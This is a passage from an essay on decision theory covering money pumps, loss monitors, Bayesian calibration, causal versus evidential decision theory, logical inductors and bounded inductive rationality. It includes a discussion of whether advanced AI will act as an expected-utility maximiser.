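His other example is the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He thought the value of its budget rose much faster than the budget itself. If value rises with the square of the budget, for instance, a charity with $1 million should exchange it for a 1-in-50 chance of $10 million, because $10 million is a hundred times as valuable and a 1-in-50 chance of it therefore has twice the expected value. He estimated that spending the institute's whole income on lottery tickets with accumulated jackpots would have increased expected utility, but he would have been very disappointed if it had done so. Some commenters doubted that the value of its budget rose faster than the budget.

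As a rough test, Armstrong suggests that such gambles have become common enough to require expected utility when avoiding money pumps by looking out for them becomes too complicated. So he allows some departures from the theory where watching is easy. But in a single extreme gamble, a loss monitor has no history of results to work with. With or without a monitor, the agent is safe from repeated exploitation there because the gamble will not recur.

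### The cost of keeping watch

Armstrong thinks the need to watch for money pumps is a reason to prefer expected utility for ordinary decisions, because even someone unlikely to meet a pump in a particular decision has to stay alert and keep working out which of two decision methods to apply. Suppose Mr. S. makes 1,000 small trades a year and spends a minute checking each one. The checking takes about 17 hours a year, which comes to $333 if his time is worth $20 an hour. It pays for itself only if it saves him from at least six rounds with a dean each year.

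Switching methods can also create a new money pump. Suppose Mr. S. follows his cyclic preferences when he feels safe, but switches to a consistent ranking when his monitor raises an alarm. In that ranking, he prefers A to C by $70. While he feels safe, a dean charges him $20 to trade A for C. The dean then does something suspicious, so Mr. S. switches to the consistent ranking and pays $70 to get A back. He has lost $90, as much as a dean could take from him in a full round without any monitor, although his behaviour in each mode seemed reasonable. To prevent this, he would have to remember what he held before the switch and take that into account too.

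Monitoring has drawbacks, but they do not show that Mr. S. should follow expected utility theory instead, because he would then have to work out consistent values for everything he might trade and give up some preferences he cares about. A monitor that takes little effort because it checks only large or repeated payments may suit him better. If he has very few opportunities to lose money, he may do best with neither.

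### Will advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to predict how very capable systems will behave. They argue that an agent is exploitable unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, and that sufficiently advanced AI will not be exploitable, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

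Thornley attacked the first premise in the same year. People often support it by appealing to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that it considers worse than another it could have followed. He examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them proves this.

| Theorem or argument | What it establishes | What is missing |
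|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage | An agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy certain axioms | Any link to avoidable losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs violate the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any requirement on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both of these |
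| Complete class | A policy avoids being worse than another by the agent's own lights only if it maximises expected utility | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they rest on disputable assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the relevant pumps by remembering which options it has turned down. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they are also in doubt. This does little to help Mr. S., since *Money-Pump Arguments* argues against cyclic preferences without assuming completeness.

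A commenter replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every change from one state of the world to another, and the prices around any loop never add up to more than zero. Then if the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to move from Z back to X, because otherwise the three prices would add up to more than zero. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and expected utility theory requires much more than that.

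As the commenter acknowledged, the theorem assumes that the agent has a price for every change and that these prices stay constant. An agent with a loss monitor violates the second assumption, because what it will pay depends on what it has already lost. Its initial prices may add up to $90 around a ring of trades, but nobody can keep collecting that sum.

The commenter's stronger reply was that Thornley had set the standard for a coherence theorem too high. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, the complete class theorem does connect avoiding such strategies with maximising expected utility. The commenter argued that English summaries of theorems rarely list every assumption, and that critics had already questioned whether AI would have complete preferences. He and Thornley agreed on most of the mathematics and that coherence alone does not show that AI will be dangerous,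 but he thought there were other plausible arguments that AI will pursue goals.

Bales is less sure than Thornley that the argument for completeness fails. Thornley asks how an AI will actually decide, while Bales asks how one could model its behaviour, and Bales suspects the argument succeeds for that purpose. He may be right about an AI that sticks to one plan, since Petersen's critic made much the same point about how such an agent behaves.

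The first gap Bales sees is continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. This looks odd, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks an advanced AI might well behave like this, for example if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

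He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid every possible money pump. Developers will work hard to make it capable, but immunity to a pump that nobody runs brings no benefit, and they could put that effort to other uses. A real exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences and have the right goods to offer, and could often use fraud or threats instead. Companies face strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks X above Y above Z, Bob ranks Y above Z above X, and Carol ranks Z above X above Y, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

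Full consistency would also take more computation than any system could manage, because it requires calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world. An AI would have to use a coarser description or an approximation. And an AI with cyclic preferences might prefer not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will use resources to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider worse than doing nothing.

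A defender of the prediction could reply that company boards are a poor guide, because testing a board's preferences is slow and expensive. If software traders could put thousands of small offers to an AI every day, they might find the cycles in its preferences much sooner, and immunity would be worth more. A reliable loss monitor would make immunity worth less, since it would cap what those traders could take even if the AI's preferences stayed inconsistent.

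Bales argues that even if the prediction were right, it would reveal nothing by itself about what an AI will do. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can still describe the agent as maximising expected utility if we suppose that it values a banana most at first, then a carrot, then an apple. Any behaviour fits the theory if utilities can vary like this, so to make predictions we have to know something about what the AI is likely to want.

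He accepts only the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation puts some pressure on advanced AI to behave like an expected utility maximiser, mainly in situations it meets often and above all where someone is likely to exploit it. For instance, an AI might be immune to every money pump that a human could run and still have inconsistent preferences about matters that never come up in its dealings with people.

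## Would an ideal expected-utility maximiser need a loss monitor?

Mr. S. needs a loss monitor because his preferences are cyclic. Suppose he has a colleague, Ms. T., who maximises expected utility. She ranks all prospects consistently, never miscalculates, and revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule. There is a good argument that a loss monitor would be no use to her.

An ideal expected-utility maximiser accepts a trade only if she likes the result at least as much as what she has. If she traded contract A for C, C for B and B for A, paying $20 each time, she would have to like having A and $60 less at least as much as having A alone. She doesn't, so she refuses at least one of the trades. Her preferences also satisfy independence, which protects her from weak pumps.

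She can still lose money through bad luck or to a better-informed partner, but her probabilities already take account of everything a monitor would record. They also take account of the offers themselves. Suppose the dean offers to pay her $1.10 if his next visitor is a student, and she must pay him $1 if it is a member of staff. She thinks students and staff are equally likely, so the bet looks worth 5 cents on average. But she also thinks there is a 10% chance that the dean has read the appointments diary. If he has, he will offer this bet whenever the next visitor is a member of staff, which is half the time. If he hasn't, there is a 10% chance that he will offer it on a whim. The chance of her getting the offer is therefore

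0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14.

Of that 0.14, 0.05 covers cases where the dean knows she will lose, and she will also lose in half of the remaining 0.09. So once she hears the offer, she puts the chance of losing at 0.095/0.14, or about 68%. The bet is now worth about −33 cents to her, so she refuses it before she has any losses to record.

Ms. T. already uses her whole record when choosing what to do, so a monitor would either leave her choice unchanged or make her take an option she expects to be worse. Mr. S. had to choose a threshold for stopping, but hers follows from her probabilities and utilities.

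### Selling two tickets and ending with exactly £10

Armstrong (2009), in *Post retracted*, withdrew an argument that even expected-utility maximisers can be money-pumped. He had thought it would work on any whose utility is not proportional to money. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such maximisers attach utility to their total wealth, not to each gain or loss separately, and that this protects them.

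Armstrong first tried to defend the argument with two tickets, one that pays £1 if a coin lands heads and one that pays £1 if it lands tails. For each ticket, he would pay the agent less than 50 pence for the right to take it later. He would then sell the agent both tickets for £1, a fair price because exactly one of them will pay, and use his rights to take them back.

A commenter called pengvado worked out what such an agent would really charge. Suppose it has £10 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. It pays £1 for the two tickets, which leaves it with £9 and a certain £1. If it gives up the heads ticket, it will have some amount of cash, y pounds, and the tails ticket. It is indifferent if

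½ log(y) + ½ log(y + 1) = log(10), so y(y + 1) = 100 and y ≈ 9.51249.

The agent has £9, so it wants 51.249 pence for the heads ticket. It then holds £9.51249 and the tails ticket, which it likes exactly as much as £10, so it wants 48.751 pence for that ticket. The two prices add up to £1, so the agent is back to exactly £10.

Armstrong's trick does work on an agent that prices each ticket as though it didn't own the other. Such an agent would value £9 plus one ticket the same as √(9 × 10) ≈ £9.487 in cash, so it would sell each ticket for 48.7 pence. If it sold both and then bought the pair back for £1, it would lose 2.6 pence. An expected-utility maximiser avoids this because its price for one ticket depends on what else it holds.

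### Losing money on purpose

An agent that loves risk can maximise expected utility and still lose money most of the time. Suppose its utility is the square of its wealth. It has £100, and someone offers it a coin toss in which it loses half its wealth or gains 45%. It loses £2.50 on average, but its expected utility rises from 10,000 to

½ × 50² + ½ × 145² ≈ 11,760,

so it accepts. After 20 tosses on the same terms, its typical (median) wealth is about £4 and its average wealth about £60, but its expected utility has risen about 26-fold. Nearly all of that comes from a tiny chance of enormous wealth.

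Armstrong thought he could drain such an agent completely, but accepted that he would need infinite resources. As pengvado pointed out, with a finite bankroll Armstrong might lose everything to the agent, and that small chance makes the gambles worthwhile to it. A loss monitor would probably raise an alarm after a few tosses. But stopping would be a mistake by the agent's own standards, and it has not been money-pumped, since the tosses could have left it far above the no-trade baseline.

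### When the truth has a probability of zero

The argument against giving Ms. T. a monitor assumes that her probabilities don't rule out the process that actually produces what she observes. Suppose they do rule it out. She believes that each visitor to the dean's office has the same unknown chance of being a student, regardless of who came before, and that nobody can predict the next one. She initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. After r students among n visitors, her probability that the next visitor is a student is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

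In fact the visitors alternate between students and staff. The dean has noticed this, so he offers her an even-money $1 bet on each visitor and picks his side first.

| Visitor | Her probability of a student | She bets on | Who comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Staff | Student |
| 2 | 2/3 | Student | Staff |
| 3 | 1/2 | Staff | Student |
| 4 | 3/5 | Student | Staff |

She loses every time, though she considers half the bets fair and the other half favourable. After 100 visitors she has lost $100. By her own reckoning, the chance of losing all 100 bets was about 1 in 10³¹, but her probability for the next visitor is still 1/2 and she is happy to bet again. She gave zero odds to the hypothesis that the dean can predict his visitors, and zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no run of losses can raise those odds. Mr. S. would do better with a crude rule to stop betting once he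 had lost $10.

### Certain of being well calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster like Ms. T. is certain that nothing of this kind will happen in the long run. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which he gave a 30% chance of rain. Dawid considers someone who makes a forecast every day, knows how all his earlier forecasts turned out, and is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. If a rule selects an endless series of days, using only what he knew when he made each forecast, he gives a probability of 1 to the claim that the proportion of those days on which the event happens will get closer and closer to his average forecast for them.

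This is because he expects each day's error (1 or 0 for the outcome, minus his forecast) to be zero on average, given everything he knows. Over a long run, errors like these average out to zero. The rule for picking days must not depend on those days' outcomes, or a critic could pick only the dry days.

Dawid uses Ms. T.'s model of independent visitors to show how a forecaster can fail such a test. Her forecasts look well calibrated overall, because she forecasts about 50% and half the visitors are students. But no visitor who comes just after a student is a student, and her forecasts for those visitors are all above 50%. She was certain that her average forecast for them and the proportion who are students would converge.

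Dawid shows that a forecaster who sees his results as he goes along would be incoherent if he adjusted his forecasts to fit his record, even though this seems sensible. Suppose his 30% forecasts have come true only 20% of the time, and he decides to say 20% the next time he feels like saying 30%. He will already know his record when he arrives at 30%, so he would be giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. Ms. T. would be doing the same if a loss monitor made her distrust her 50%.

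Dawid found the result disturbing. He accepts a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give a probability of zero to anything that could happen. One can make an exception for a dart hitting an exact point on the board, but not for poor calibration, which is common among real forecasters. He concludes that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as he would treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, and should change or replace them if they do badly for long enough. He admits that this is incoherent and may not lead to better forecasts.

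Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent set of probabilities can correct itself for every such test. Dawid had thought it doubtful but possible that one existed, which would have removed the conflict.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. He did not find it unreasonable to believe that one will be well calibrated in the infinitely distant future, and he pointed out that no finite run of results can contradict a statement about the limit. But he thought that nobody could write down in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery. If so, a real person's probabilities are only an approximation, and results can show that it is a bad one.

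A coherent forecaster's certainty that it will be well calibrated in the long run depends on seeing how its forecasts turn out. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the results of earlier forecasts need not expect to be well calibrated. A loss monitor requires a full record of results, and an agent that keeps such a record can't coherently doubt its long-run calibration.

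### Is the certainty arrogant?

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that such results count against Bayesianism, the view that rational learning consists of updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Suppose Ms. T. sees an endless series of ones and zeros, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it will eventually repeat the same block forever. No finite stretch can settle the question. Suppose also that she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some continuations would bring her probability of repetition to at least 50% and others would bring it below that.

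Someone who knows her probabilities can then keep her from ever reaching an answer by showing her digits until her probability reaches 50%, then digits that bring it below 50%, and so on forever. Belot proves that in one mathematical sense nearly all series of digits will defeat an open-minded agent like this. But Bayesianism requires her to be certain that she won't meet such a series. Belot thinks a reasonable person could adopt the best method available and still allow that it might fail.

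He also extends Dawid's result with a forecaster who gives a probability of snow every day. Suppose it snows whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or more. However the forecaster updates, he is then badly wrong both on days when his forecast is below 50% and on days when it isn't, but he is still certain that his errors will average out to zero on each kind of day.

According to *Bayesian Humility* (2016), Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Under this rule, if the possibilities in an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. An agent that rejects the rule may doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. Dawid assumed the rule in his proof, but believed that dropping it would not change his general conclusion. *Pride and Probability*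 finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several natural kinds of problem, though not for some more complex ones.

*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry largely disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. That is the relevant case for money pumps, since nobody makes infinitely many trades. Ms. T. gives a tiny probability to losing 100 bets in a row. She loses money because she would put such a streak down to bad luck, having ruled out every other explanation. This seems to me much more harmful than her certainty about the infinite long run.

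### Checking from outside

Statisticians meet Ms. T.'s problem whenever they fit a model that leaves out the truth. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that models nearly always do, at least in social science. Updating then favours whichever available hypothesis fits the data least badly, and the others lose probability exponentially as the data accumulate. For Ms. T., the least bad hypothesis is that each visitor has a 50% chance of being a student. She loses every bet, yet after 100 visitors she is fairly sure that the chance is within 10 percentage points of 50%, and after 10,000 that it is within one.

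Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the model from outside, by using the fitted model to simulate new data sets and looking for ways the real data differ. If Ms. T. simulated many series of 100 visitors, a typical series would switch between students and staff about 49 times, and hardly any would switch more than 65. Her real series switches 99 times. She can see that something is wrong with her model without having another one ready. Gelman and Shalizi say that physicists likewise knew by about 1900 that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

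They describe how such checks changed their research on American voters. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

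Many Bayesians reply that a wider prior would serve the same purpose. Gelman and Shalizi quote Mark Schervish, who says that anyone willing to consider further models should add them to the list and update over the longer list. This would have worked well for Ms. T. If she had given one chance in a million to the hypothesis that visitors alternate, starting with a student, she would have thought it about as likely as not after 18 visitors, and she would have lost only $7. Her old probabilities were exactly even at each odd-numbered visitor, so the slightest suspicion of this pattern would have made her refuse to bet on staff. At the even-numbered visitors, she would have accepted and lost the first seven bets, up to visitor 14, and refused the rest.

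Ms. T. had to think of alternation first, though. Gelman and Shalizi argue that a catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" is not a simple fix. She could give it a 1% probability, but to update that probability she would have to say how likely each series of visitors is if something unknown is going on. They also think a prior covering every model compatible with what we know would be too unwieldy to use.

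Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts that updating alone cannot show whether the least bad hypothesis is any good. He recommends using the results of a posterior predictive check to build a larger model, then updating within that model. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that the usual account of Bayesian statistics wrongly leaves out model checking, but defend a fully Bayesian way of doing it.

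The disagreement is partly about what counts as Bayesian. Shafer showed that any bet against a probability amounts to a likelihood ratio in favour of some alternative, so even an outside check implicitly favours one. An agent with unlimited time and imagination would not need a separate monitor to find its errors, because it could give every such alternative some probability from the start. An agent that can consider only a few hypotheses at once does need one, and a record of losses is an easy way to find out that the right hypothesis is missing.

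### The Adversarial Offer

An agent can also lose money repeatedly when its probabilities are accurate and its preferences are consistent. Under expected utility theory, an agent weights outcomes by their probabilities, but the theory leaves open which probabilities to use when the agent's choice is evidence about something it can't affect. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent makes the choice. Causal decision theory accounts only for what the choice could cause, and keeps the probability of anything already settled the same for every option.

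In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) designed a game to exploit the second approach. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

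Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing $3. A purchase costs $1 and returns 0.25 × $3 = 75 cents on average, so the average loss is 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist therefore buys nothing.

Suppose that Ms. T. follows causal decision theory. She thinks there is a probability p₀ that the seller predicted she would buy nothing, p₁ that the seller predicted box 1, and p₂ that she predicted box 2. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money if the seller predicted box 2 or nothing, and box 2 contains money if the seller predicted box 1 or nothing. The chances of the two boxes containing money therefore add up to

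(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. So at least one box has a chance of 50% or more, and is worth at least $1.50 to her. She expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. As soon as she has paid, she takes her own choice into account, lowers the chance to 25%, and regrets the purchase.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she predicted correctly only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. Ms. T. would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller would make 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a computer program, a seller with a copy of its code could predict its choices perfectly, unless it had access to a source of randomness.

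They also turn the game into a sure loss. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's game for 20 cents. Ms. T. predicts her Tuesday choice as she would predict anyone else's, and expects it to cost her 25 cents. So she pays the 20 cents, although she could have kept her money by refusing both offers. Like Mr. S. in the Upfront Money Pump, she pays before she has a loss to record. The seller doesn't have to know more than she does, since a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes.

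This is an exception to the claim that an expected-utility maximiser never accepts a sure loss. Ms. T.'s preferences among outcomes are consistent, and she learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. But on Monday she expects buying a box to lose money, and on Tuesday she expects it to make money.

A defender of causal decision theory can say that Ms. T. is right on Tuesday. At least one box always contains $3, nothing she does can change which, and walking away leaves that money behind. Causal decision theorists argue similarly about Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second box containing $1,000. They take both boxes because the million is already in the closed box or it isn't. But they usually excuse ending up poorer by saying that the predictor never gave them a chance at the million. Ms. T. can't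 say this, because she could have walked away with all her money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to repair causal decision theory. If Ms. T. could toss a coin that the seller couldn't predict, each box would be full half the time and she would gain 50 cents on average. But the theory never makes her strictly prefer tossing the coin, and the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever he predicted a toss. Ms. T. could also commit to a policy for both days. This would save her the 20 cents on Monday but would not stop her from buying a box when Tuesday's game is the only decision. Finally, she could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each box by the worst of them. She would then buy nothing, but she would no longer be maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

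### Would a record of losses stop her?

Armstrong describes a repeated game that tests whether a causal decision theorist could learn to stop. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. A very good predictor independently predicts which number she will say. If the prediction is right, she loses 1 unit of utility and plays another round. If it is wrong, she gains 3 and the game ends.

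An evidential decision theorist soon leaves. If she thinks the predictor has a chance q of being right, a round is worth

3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q

to her, which is negative once q is above 75%. If she starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, q reaches 80% after three losses in a row and she stops playing.

Even if Ms. T. has lost 100 rounds and is convinced that the predictor is nearly always right, she treats the prediction as something her choice can't affect. She says "zero" or "one", whichever she thinks is less likely to have been predicted. She therefore thinks she has at least a 50% chance of winning, so the round is worth at least ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to her. If she judges each round separately, she will never leave.

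Her record can still influence her if she looks ahead. The game continues only if she loses, and she predicts her own later choices in the ordinary way, so she expects to lose any later rounds too. Suppose she thinks that the two predictions are equally likely this time, and that if she loses she will go on to lose L more rounds. Playing is then worth

½ × 3 + ½ × (−1 − L) = 1 − L/2,

so she leaves if L is more than 2. Her losses have taught her to distrust her later choices, but not the one she is making now.

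This way out is unavailable if today's choice has no effect on whether she plays tomorrow. Suppose the seller makes the Adversarial Offer every morning. After 1,000 purchases, 500 of each box, Ms. T. has typically found $3 on 250 mornings and is $250 poorer. She and an evidential decision theorist could agree on every probability in this record and still make different choices.

| | Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
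|---|---|---|
| The probability it uses | That box 1 contains $3 if she buys it | That box 1 contains $3, whatever she does |
| What the record suggests | 25% | 50% |
| Value of box 1 | 75 cents | $1.50 |
| Choice | Keep the dollar | Buy a box |

Some readers of Armstrong's game objected that the player's mistake is in her beliefs about the world, not her decision theory. They argued that after so many losses she should conclude that her thinking affects the prediction. If she came to believe that her choice causes the prediction, she would leave. But in the Adversarial Offer the seller filled the boxes yesterday, so that belief would be false, and she would do better only because she was wrong about what causes the prediction.

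A loss monitor can help Ms. T. if it blocks her purchases as well as reporting her losses. A rule against buying more boxes once she had lost $10 would have saved her $240 of the $250. Every evening she expects to lose 25 cents the next morning, so she would pay up to that much for a monitor that stopped her. She would have to be unable to switch it off, because by the morning she would pay at least 50 cents to be rid of it.

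## Can resistance to exploitation be part of what defines a rational agent?

Ms. T. is right, by the standards of causal decision theory, to buy a box every morning, however much the earlier ones have cost her. For an ideal agent like her, rationality means having consistent preferences and probabilities, and protection from exploitation is at best a by-product. Two theories for reasoners with limited computing power instead include an account of gains and losses in the definition of a rational agent, and consistent beliefs or good choices follow from it.

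Such reasoners need their own theory because ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematical truths. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A coherent agent must give a statement at least as much probability as any statement that implies it. So the agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

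More computing power would not solve this. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function can give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 and also add up the probabilities of incompatible statements correctly. So nobody could build a Ms. T. who has opinions about all of arithmetic. Any real reasoner with opinions that broad will be inconsistent somewhere, and someone who finds the inconsistency can make money from it. The theories differ on how much money that person can make.

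### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner thinks a conjecture is 70% likely, anyone may buy or sell shares in it for 70 cents. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes a few more theorems every day.

A trader is a program that sees the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change gradually as prices change. To see why, consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share of it is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. If the trader's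 orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does not trade.

Each day, we value a trader's holdings in every way that is logically consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the prices if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no fast trader exploits.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. Until then, the trader could lose all it has spent, which is less than $5. From day 10, each share is certainly worth $1. The trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and $500 ahead by day 1,000, so it exploits the reasoner.

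A trader can also exploit prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose shares in two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and someone proves that at least one of the sentences is true. A trader that buys ten shares in each pays $5 for shares worth at least $10, and it can do this every day until the prices change. This is a Dutch book, and Garrabrant and colleagues see their criterion as a weaker version of the old requirement that a reasoner's prices never allow one. Their reasoner may lose money to a Dutch book for a while, but no fast program can keep making money from it forever.

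A logical inductor's prices become coherent over time. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. The prices must therefore converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone has proved the individual cases. If a fast program can list theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof takes to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

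### Building prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in four steps:

1. List the traders. Pair every possible program with every time limit of the permitted kind. If a program has not produced a valid order when its time is up, it does not trade that day. Every fast trader appears somewhere in this list. Trader number k joins on day k, so only finitely many trade on any one day.
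2. Give each a budget. Make copies of every trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a copy's order could take its losses beyond its budget, shrink the order. A trader that would never have lost that much trades as before.
3. Combine them. Add all the orders together, after multiplying those of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). The most that the whole combination can lose is the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all the copies, which is $2.
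4. Set the prices. Find prices at which the combination would buy a sentence only for $1 and sell one only for nothing, since neither trade can make a profit. Such prices exist because the orders change gradually. The algorithm searches for a close approximation, at which the combination can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. That is 50 cents on the first day and 25 on the second, and the total never reaches $1.

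If any trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would make unlimited gains. Those gains would still be unlimited after being scaled down, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the combination would also make unlimited gains. But the combination always makes less than $1, so no trader can exploit these prices.

The same sums limit what each trader can win. If trader k's copy with budget b gains G dollars, the combination gains at least G/2^(k+b) − 2. This has to be less than 1, so

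G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

The limit holds on every day, counting trader k's trades from day k. With a budget of $1, trader 1 always gains less than $12, but the limit is $6,144 for trader 10 and about $6.4 billion for trader 30. For a reasoner with $10,000 to lose, the limit rules out losing everything only against the first ten traders, and only if the reasoner faces them one at a time.

Unlike Mr. S., this reasoner can learn without losing real money. It runs the traders itself and adjusts its prices before anyone outside can trade at them, so it is more like someone who tests his beliefs with imaginary bets than someone who checks his bank balance.

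### Why nobody can set a date

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every theorem approaches $1, but that no program can calculate how long this will take. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin of error, and calculate a day after which the price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a day on which the price is lower than the program's calculation allows for a theorem. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second search will succeed. One search would therefore always finish, and we could settle every question of provability, which logicians have shown no program can do.

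This applies to every logical inductor, so a cleverer design would not help. The definition also places no limits on prices over any finite period, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for a million days and still be a logical inductor if it behaved well afterwards.

Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit, because at any finite stage we don't know how close we are to the final value, or even whether we are above or below it. For beings with finite time, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They don't accept John Maynard Keynes's quip that in the long run we are all dead as an objection to every method that relies on long-run results, since statisticians routinely use results about very large samples. But those results usually come with some idea of how fast the errors shrink.

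Their objection applies to limit-computable probabilities in general, and it is strong when someone wants to know whether to believe a particular conjecture today. A logical inductor assigns the conjecture a probability today, but doesn't show how far that probability still has to move. The objection is weaker for exploitation, because the limit on each trader's gains holds every day, though for most traders that limit is too high to be useful in practice.

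### Recommendations and promises

Logical inductors have beliefs but do not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality for an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. In one example, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly. It almost certainly can't, and the sensible choice seems to be the 0.6.

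At each decision, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate. To count as rational, the agent has to satisfy two conditions.

- No overestimation: the average of its estimates minus its rewards must approach zero or stay below it in the long run.
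- Coverage: if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must also keep testing it, by choosing what the hypothesis recommends. The agent records the rewards from these tests minus the promised amounts. On the occasions when it rejects the hypothesis, the running total must fall without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimated 1 would never reject a hypothesis and so would have none to test, but it would overestimate unless it always received 1. Always estimating 0 would rule out overestimation, but the agent would then be rejecting reliable hypotheses. To meet both conditions, an agent has to estimate as much as any reliable hypothesis promises and earn that much on average.

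Suppose the agent faces the choice about π repeatedly, with a more remote digit each time. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward of 0.6 and promises 0.6. The reward is always exactly what was promised, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6. Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn an average of at least 0.6. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the certain reward nearly every time.

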